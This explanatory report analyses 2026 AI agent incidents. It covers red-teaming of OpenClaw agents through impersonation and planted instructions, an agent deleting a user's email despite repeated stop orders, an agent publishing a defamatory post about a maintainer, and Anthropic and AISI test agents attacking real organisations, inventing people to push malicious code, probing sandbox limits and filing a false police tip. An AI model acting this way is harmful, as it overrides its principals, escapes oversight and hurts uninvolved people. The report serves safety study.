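
Amazon has since changed its guidance for engineers. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that guidance from October tells them to embrace AI but recognise when it does not help. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes revised role guidelines that emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. This is a sensible correction to a weekly-use target, which gives people a reason to use an agent even for a repair they could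 do more safely by hand. Neither article connects the change to the outages.

To find out whether controlled friction worked, Amazon would have to compare severe incidents per thousand changes before, during and after the 90 days. Counting incidents isn't enough, because if they fell from four to two while engineers made half as many changes, each change would be as risky as before. Amazon would have reduced incidents only by making changes more slowly.

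## OpenClaw: personal agents in a laboratory and in daily use

Amazon could respond to its outages by putting a second reviewer on every critical change, but someone who runs a personal agent at home usually has no one to do that. In early 2026 many people started running personal agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an assistant with its own memory, schedule and access to a computer. That February, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. The same month, one owner lost control of an agent that was deleting her email, and another agent published an attack on a stranger.

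### What OpenClaw adds to a model

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw so that people could run an assistant on their own machine and talk to it through an ordinary messaging app. By the end of January, it was two months old, was on its third name and had more than 114,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on GitHub, according to *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026). Willison also thought OpenClaw was the most likely current candidate for a "Challenger disaster", because malicious text can hijack agents of this kind.

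An OpenClaw agent keeps its memory in plain text files. One file holds its operating instructions, another, called SOUL.md, describes its character, and others hold notes on its owner and its tools. OpenClaw includes these files in the model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. Lasting facts go into a separate file that loads only in private conversations. The agent wakes every half hour, and its owner can also schedule tasks for set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. The agent can also run shell commands, which let it do almost anything on the computer that its user account allows.

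OpenClaw supports firmer limits than written instructions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an option to run shell commands in a sandbox and an approval manager that holds high-risk actions until a person authorises them. But written instructions are easier to set up, and the owners described in this section relied heavily on them.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

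For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people and each other on Discord, a group chat service. The researchers deliberately gave them broad access, including an unrestricted shell, no limits on tool use and, in some cases, administrator rights. Participants then tried to break them using methods such as impersonation, emotional pressure and hidden instructions.

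The agents were less independent than this suggests. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and setting up email took a lot of human help. Even agents told to act on their own tended to ask for detailed directions, so most of what they did began with a message from a person.

The paper presents eleven main case studies of varying severity. In several, agents gave private emails to strangers or obeyed an impostor. In another, the fault lay with a model provider whose service cut off answers about politically sensitive news. One case is mostly a success, in which one agent taught another to download research papers.

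### The agent that disabled its own email

Natalie Shapira emailed Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris Wendler, and asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then announced on a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only", which revealed to everyone there that a secret existed.

Shapira asked Ash to delete the email, but Ash's email program had no delete command. Ash offered several alternatives, including having Shapira delete the copy in her own sent folder or letting Ash reset the whole email account, which it said would delete every message. Neither would have worked, because deleting a sent email leaves the recipient's copy in place, and the reset affected only the email software on Ash's virtual machine. Shapira chose the reset and confirmed it when Ash asked. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone.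 Wendler found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the email software by hand.

An approval step protects an owner only if the agent sends the request to the owner. Ash stopped for approval before a destructive step, as most operators would want, but it asked Shapira, who had no authority over the account, instead of Wendler, who did and was on the same Discord server.

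A delete command would have prevented most of the damage, because Ash would have removed only one email and Wendler would have kept a working account. But Ash would still have destroyed part of its owner's records at someone else's request, and Wendler might never have found out. The paper suggests that it would have been better to ask Shapira to change the password, which would have made any remaining copies of the email harmless.

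### Requests from people who were not the owner

OpenClaw identifies the agent's owner in the model's prompt. The owner's authority over the agent's behaviour therefore depends partly on a prompt rule, which has the same weaknesses as any other.

Two agents called Doug and Mira ran shell commands, listed files and created new ones for researchers who had no authority over them, without involving their owner. They generally complied if a request did not look harmful, even when it had no apparent purpose. A researcher who claimed to be short of time pressured Ash into handing over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, Jarvis sent it with the number included. Doug gave away its owner's private email address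 while refusing to arrange a meeting with the owner.

In these cases, the agents' decisions depended more on how a request sounded than on who made it. That is a poor test, because a request for a list of emails can sound harmless and do more damage than a rude question. Refusing everyone except the owner would not work either, because an assistant that ignores strangers cannot arrange a meeting or return a pair of shoes. The owner has to decide what each group may ask for. For example, anyone might be allowed to ask when the owner is free, while only the owner can have the agent run a command or open old emails.

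The harness also has to identify who is sending each message. Each Discord account has an identifier that stays the same when the user changes their display name. When a researcher switched to Wendler's name in a channel where they had already been talking to Ash, Ash noticed the mismatch and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the same name as proof of identity. It then deleted its memory files on the impostor's orders and let the impostor take over administrative access.

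Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent identifier into the agent's instructions. A harness that compares identifiers and blocks privileged requests from anyone but the owner would be safer still, because the check would not depend on the model. This works on Discord but is harder for an agent that also takes requests by email and other routes. A similar gap in verification allowed forged board minutes to fool Claudius.

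### A conversation that lasted nine days

The looping experiments began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop.

Their first attempt failed because Ash, asked to watch its files until nothing changed, checked for about three minutes, concluded that they were stable and stopped. In the second, Ash had to update a file and also monitor it. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" In the third, another agent, Flux, mistook its own Discord messages for those of a twin and posted its source code to compare the two, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

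The fourth attempt worked. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question every time. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is about 45,000 English words, which is not much text for nine days. The agents also designed a procedure for coordinating with each other without being asked.

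The background programs are more worrying than the chat because they can run unnoticed for months, as one developer's overpriced cloud database did, while anyone who opens the channel can see a long conversation. An operator can prevent both problems by giving every scheduled or repeated task an end date that the software running it enforces.

### What the agents resisted

The paper also describes five cases in which the agents mostly resisted. One agent dismissed more than 14 variations of text disguised as system commands. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, although the researcher presented this as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had disclosed the Social Security number, refused to alter stored email records even though it was technically able to.

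Doug and Mira also rejected an email in which a researcher posed as their owner and claimed that someone had stolen the owner's Discord account. They were right to reject it, but their method was bad because they asked the Discord account whether it was genuine, and a thief would also have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support. They would have refused a real owner who had lost the account in the same way.

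In the most encouraging case, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira complied. The two later exchanged summaries of their work. Nobody had told them to discuss the researcher, but Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both. Mira agreed to stop and asked their owner for guidance.

### Which failures engineering can fix

Shapira and colleagues call a failure contingent if better engineering could probably remove it, and fundamental if it comes from how agents based on language models work. Ash's lack of a delete command is a contingent failure. Their main example of a fundamental problem is that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. An email that Ash has to summarise arrives in the same form as an order from Wendler, so Ash can end up following an instruction planted in the email.

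Many failures have both parts. Engineers can give an agent a private workspace, but it may still post confidential material in a public channel if it does not track who can read what. The paper argues that adding abilities without solving such problems could make agents less safe.

The study did not test any repairs, so this classification is a reasoned argument, not an experimental result. Operators can limit the damage even from a "fundamental" failure now, while researchers work on the models. For example, an agent that cannot reliably recognise a planted order will still do little harm if it has no tool for carrying the order out.

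The paper attributes many of the failures to the agents rarely recognising the limits of their own competence. It uses a scale by Reuth Mirsky, one of its authors, that runs from no autonomy at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. A level 2 agent can carry out a well-defined task. A level 3 agent can also recognise that a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The OpenClaw agents had a level 2 understanding, but they could install software and rewrite their own instructions, which the authors consider suitable for level 4.

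Ash had two background programs running. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down, but it left the programs running and offered to build a larger version. The model could describe the danger when asked, but this did not change what the agent did. The finding has exceptions, since Mira asked for guidance and the agents sometimes passed suspicious emails to their owners.

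### Why the study gives no failure rate

Ash wiped its email setup at a stranger's request, and one documented case is enough to prove that such a failure can happen. But the study does not show how often operators should expect it, and the researchers say they did not set out to estimate this.

The eleven main cases and five resisted ones, for example, don't show that agents fail about two-thirds of the time, because participants were looking for failures and could keep trying until they found one. Several had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone found a way, and the study did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The results don't support a ranking of the two models either. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, appears in most of the serious cases, but it may have been attacked more often, and nobody gave the Claude agents the same set of tests.

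Without an unrestricted shell, Ash could not have started permanent background programs as easily, so an operator who grants less access should expect fewer of these failures. But the access was not unrealistically broad, since an agent on its owner's home computer can reach even more. The least realistic part of the set-up was probably the 20 experts trying to cause trouble. No attacker seems to have been involved in the two incidents from ordinary use.

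### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on making advanced AI do what people intend. She is Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", according to Fortune (2026). She tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she came to trust it because it performed well there. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox.

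Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started clearing the inbox anyway. A note in one of its commands read "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

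Yue blamed compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to process at once, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The test inbox had been small enough to avoid this, but the real one was not, and she wrote that compaction lost her instruction. Tom's Hardware adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to look at this one. If the summary kept that job but dropped her condition, the agent was left with an order to clear out email.

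This diagnosis is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and she was not sure of all of it. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Compaction also does not explain why the agent did not obey Yue's orders to stop, since she sent them during the deletion. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have received them and carried on; the screenshot does not show which. Either way, Yue was relying on chat messages, which, unlike an off switch, could not force the agent to stop.

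The laboratory case closest to Yue's is Ash's encounter with the impostor. Ash had become suspicious in one channel, but in a new channel it no longer had the text that justified its suspicion. Yue's agent similarly lost the sentence that had been restraining it. The failures involving non-owners are different because Yue owned the agent and had every right to give it orders. When Wendler overruled a researcher who had talked Ash into leaving its own server, Ash obeyed at once.

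### How a summary loses an instruction

Yue's posts prompted *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested her explanation. The researchers asked an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, when the harness summarised the conversation. A scripted message such as "continue" then told the agent to go on, but did not authorise any deletions. After that message, it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

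The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent), so losing the instruction made a violation far more likely. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

In a broader set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17 percent of instructions like this one. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept from less than 7 percent to 98 percent, depending on the setting. Shorter conversations generally lost fewer instructions, which fits Yue's good experience with a small inbox.

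More capable models have the same weakness. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

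Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule that someone typed into the conversation exists only there. Compacting more often made little difference to how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks. An operator who checks only whether the work is getting done would therefore not notice that the rules had disappeared.

Wang and colleagues propose a program that collects such instructions separately and adds them back after each summary. In their three controlled settings, over 90 percent of the instructions survived. OpenClaw users can do something similar by hand by writing a rule in the file of operating instructions, which loads on every turn. The agent then sees the rule even if the summary omits it, unless the agent has edited it out of the file. OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important notes before compaction, but the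 agent may not save the right ones.

For Yue's request, read-only access would have been better than any of these. An agent that only suggests deletions just needs to read email. With that access, Yue's agent could not have deleted her email even if it had forgotten the instruction completely.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The other incident harmed someone who had not chosen to use an agent. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been flooding such projects with poor contributions, so matplotlib required a human behind each code contribution who could show that they understood it. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published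 accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through the maintainer's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. The post attributed the rejection to insecurity and fear of competition and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

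The submission and the link were public, so there is little doubt about either, but it is less certain that the agent acted on its own. In a later post, Shambaugh reports that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggests that a program was running the account, but a person could still have ordered the attack. The operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote it without direction at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved it at 20 percent, and that a person was posing as an agent at 5 percent. These are one well-informed victim's estimates, and nobody has verified the operator's story, so the incident is only a probable case of an agent acting alone.

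If the operator's account is true, the operator made a series of bad decisions. The SOUL.md file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down". It also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole", which was ineffective. The operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared, and the agent could edit the file, so it may have written the line itself. Shapira and colleagues criticise agents for failing to hand decisions to a person. This agent at least reported comments on its work, but the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

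The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. This isolation did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish whatever it wrote. If each post had required approval, a person would have had the chance to read the attack before it was published, though an operator this uninterested might have approved it unread. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. It ran for six days after the attack appeared.

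Two laboratory cases resemble this one. Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. In a test after the main two weeks, it also emailed its contacts serious accusations against a fictitious person. The paper argues that agents don't reliably understand who their actions affect or what they owe those people, and MJ Rathbun's post is consistent with that. But Ash sent the accusations only after someone posing as its owner told it to, whereas a routine rejection was apparently enough to prompt MJ Rathbun's post.

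Shambaugh also had far less recourse than the people Ash upset, who knew Wendler and could complain to him. Shambaugh had to appeal publicly for the agent's operator to get in touch, and could ask for the agent to be shut down only after the operator did. The agent's GitHub account has since become inactive.

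## Anthropic's test agents that reached real organisations

In 2026, agents that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of several organisations. Unlike Scott Shambaugh, who knew that an agent had attacked him, the victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic studies its models' behaviour professionally, so it should have been better prepared than someone running OpenClaw at home. It has also published far more about these incidents than Amazon did about its outages, including corrections to its first account.

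### From OpenAI's disclosure to Anthropic's review

AI companies test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks to learn what safeguards it needs before release. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, where an agent must find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on an invented company's network. Anthropic switches off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability. The agent is told to attack and can spend many hours doing so, which is safe only if it can't reach real systems.

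On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which an agent might have obtained internet access. It found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the second day it had identified six runs, the earliest from April, in which agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

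In four of the six runs, agents reached the same company and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another run, an agent published a harmful package in the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before the registry removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent then accessed more of that company's systems. In the sixth run, an agent scanned about 9,000 possible targets and got into one company's application.

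In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that one of the four runs in the first case had also deleted a user's account. It added that all 15 systems in the second case probably belonged to security firms that deliberately install new packages in isolation to inspect them, which made that case look somewhat less serious.

Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. It published its findings on 30 July, while still trying to reach one of the three. But it took about three months to detect what had happened in the April runs, even though the transcripts, the full logs of what each agent did, existed throughout that time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally ran automated reviews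 on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate could be much higher among runs that actually had an open connection. An agent in a properly sealed environment can't harm an outsider however badly it behaves, and the total doesn't show how many runs were open.

### A false statement in the prompt

Anthropic's prompt told every agent that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew about the connection until the July review. The agents did not have to break out of anything, and Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say so.

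Either company could have checked for internet access before the first run by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that validating the connections beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Each company seems to have relied on the other without verifying the connections itself.

The prompt included the false statement "You have no internet access", which was weaker than a rule such as "Do not use the internet". A rule would still have applied if an agent found a connection. The statement did not forbid using one, and it gave the agents some reason to conclude that any connection they found led to more of the simulation. The prompt also did not limit where they could look for the flag.

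A second mistake was the choice of name. In the test behind the first four runs, Irregular's invented company shared its name with a real website. When the agents made no progress against the simulated target, they found the real company online and attacked it instead. The shared name would have been harmless in a sealed environment, and a web search before the test would have revealed the problem.

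A time limit also caused trouble in one run. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, but this one's environment was set to shut down the target machine after 24 hours. Anthropic reports that the agent was still working on the machine when it shut down. The agent's search for the missing machine led to the 9,000 scans.

By the end of August, Anthropic had concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It said the tests had lacked explicit boundaries in the prompt, a procedure for checking that an environment was sealed, and monitoring that allowed intervention during a run.

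Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one test environment in 50 has an open connection by mistake, and an operator builds 200 of them. With no other defence, about four tests would run on the open internet. If a check before each test catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, the expected number falls to 0.4. If a live monitor then stops nine out of ten harmful runs, it falls to 0.04. This calculation only works if the layers fail independently. But Anthropic has said that tests with purely fictional targets can look low-risk because nothing in them is real. If an operator skips the monitoring for that reason, one unchecked assumption has disabled two layers.

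### What three models did with the evidence

Three models were involved in the six runs, and each responded differently as signs accumulated that its targets were real.

The four runs involving the company with the shared name used Claude Opus 4.7. In all four, the agent eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

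The agent that published the harmful package ran on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, it described them in its reasoning as scripted parts of the exercise.

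The third was a research model that Anthropic uses only internally. After losing its target, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Much later it recognised that a system it had broken into belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. It declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

In July Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the only one to stop unprompted. It also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and that caution turned out to be more justified than the reassurance.

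### Three explanations in six weeks

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to" an operational failure than an alignment failure. An operational failure is a failure in how people set up and supervise a system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Sealing the environment solves the problem if the fault was purely operational, but if the models were also at fault, they may do something similar where an operator has opened the connection on purpose.

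On 31 August Anthropic described the same incidents as an operational failure plus two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted evidence to preserve the idea that everything was simulated. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought its set-up had contributed, because the prompt was false and one target's name was misleading.

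The fuller assessment of 9 September still reported both problems but withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic had written in July that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, and now wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its mistake was similar to taking the PocketOS agent's confession at face value, although Anthropic at least had reasoning that its agents wrote before they acted.

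The new explanation adds to the old one. Anthropic still believes that none of these incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. It came to accept both causes within six weeks, whereas Amazon, faced with the same question about its December outage, kept attributing it to "user error".

### What repeated trials showed

To test its explanations, Anthropic reran parts of the incidents. Its researchers cut off a run's transcript at a chosen point, changed something in the text and had the model continue from there many times. This shows which information would have changed the agent's next action. Because other models simulated some of the tool results and graded most of the answers, Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

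The researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the agent had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be probable signs of real systems. While working on its task during the incident, the agent had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1 percent.

Recognising the evidence was not enough to stop the agent either. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of reality led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of reruns, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

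Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the text ended with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The figure fell to 40 percent when the agent had taken three more steps after the reminder. The reminder was still there in full, unlike Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent, which was apparently lost when the software summarised the conversation. Limits stated only once, at the start of a day-long run, are therefore unlikely to have much effect.

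Opus 4.7 changed its behaviour when told that access was forbidden, but further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. When the researchers asked it during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89 percent of the time. It also claimed to be authorised 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had given permission, it conceded in every case that nobody had. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which the agent touched the system from 69 to 23 percent, and a clear prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

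The internal research model, which had been the encouraging example, turned out to be less reliable than it seemed. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its good behaviour in July was at least partly luck.

Anthropic also changed the same model's instructions so that it could end an impossible task, without penalty, by using a command and giving a valid reason. The model then gave up in every rerun within four steps of losing its target. At a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps in 40 percent of reruns. Operators can add this option with almost no effort, and it works best before the agent has started looking for alternatives.

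Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note (27 percent of its answers) than when they did not (13 percent).

### The incident that the first review missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its July search had missed. Claude had done much of that search, and Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly. One of the missed runs, from January 2026, was a fourth incident that had gone undetected for about seven months. It brought the total to seven runs.

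An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that it could not finish the task. It tried to give up, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Unable to stop, it explored its surroundings, got into an outside organisation's machine, changed settings there and read one person's personal information.

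Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three, largely because of the model's attempts to quit. That is a fair view of the model, but the incident arguably reflects worse on Anthropic's operations than any of the others, since a working exit command would probably have ended the run before it harmed anyone.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic already knew about all four before the larger search began. It had found the first three within two days, and the fourth because it was preparing material for someone else to check. The larger search was useful mainly for showing that there was probably nothing worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts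 to find four models* concludes that almost no other developer could manage detection on this scale, but finding these four incidents did not require it.

The Next Web also describes the incidents as a problem with the supply chain for tests, because the same partner, Irregular, built the environments for all four. This explains the open connections well but not why the models carried on, and some of the incidents that came to light later did not involve Irregular.

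### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI, which tests new models for the British government, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

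In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm, but conceded that several cases came close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance. As in the attack on Shambaugh, a maintainer of free software who had no part in the experiment had to deal with the agent.

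AISI's detection was much faster than Anthropic's. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But this was general monitoring for the whole network, and a monitor designed for the exercise could have blocked the agents or caught them on the first day.

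Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July and had identified its three incidents by the 24th, the day before AISI's trouble began, but did not publish them until the 30th. Neither organisation's announcement mentions a private warning in between. A warning might have led AISI to reconsider its open connection, although OpenAI's disclosure on the 21st apparently had not.

AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. Replacing the model had made the unchanged set-up more dangerous. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise could not be solved within its limits. That probably encouraged the worst behaviour, but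 some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

These incidents support the second half of Anthropic's revised explanation. AISI's agents were supposed to have internet access, so a false statement that they had none cannot explain what they did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other providers showed it too.

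Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests and now requires a specific justification.

### Whether newer models behave better

For its September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. It ran the exercise 150 times and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent of runs. The figures for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were 31 and 33 percent.

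The newer models are a clear improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every model before it. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored between 21 and 27 percent on the same test, and Sonnet 5 scored only 12 percent. Mythos 5 looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady trend. The percentages overstate the danger in ordinary use, because another model was steering each run towards bad behaviour.

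Anthropic ran a second set of simulations, about ordinary programming and data work, to measure how often agents tried to get past the boundary of their sandbox when they could not otherwise finish. Mythos 5 tried in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its own chart shows a higher rate, 70 percent, for the older Sonnet 4.6. This kind of recklessness therefore predates the newest models and also occurs in agents that were not told to attack anything.

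Anthropic traces part of Mythos 5's behaviour to a decision the company made during training. It trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on exercises that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

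Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement may come from better training or from the models being more aware of being tested. Anthropic's own data do not settle the question, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Settling it would require a test that a model cannot tell from reality. The surest way to build one is to connect the test to real systems, which no operator should now want to do.

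### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further incidents from its evaluations and everyday internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic withheld names and details, partly at the request of the organisations.

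The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, where it filled in and submitted a form for sending tips to the police.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the agent claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Unlike the AI Village emails, which stated that an AI system wrote them, this message read as if it came from a human witness.

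Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Although a false murder tip is arguably destructive, the operator's rules, as at PocketOS, had not named the action that did the damage. A list of forbidden actions is always likely to have gaps when the agent may land on any page on the web. Anthropic could instead have let the agent read any page but used the harness to block it from sending anything to sites the company did not control. Agents could have practised on copies of forms that were not connected to a police department.

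The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Anthropic had no part in this fortunate outcome. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the agent sent the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, Anthropic's notice would have come too late to prevent wasted work or distress to the victim's family.

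It is unclear whether the scan of 481 million transcripts included this run. If it did, the scan may have missed the tip because Anthropic was looking for more serious incidents, such as break-ins, and the tip was only a few polite sentences in a web form.

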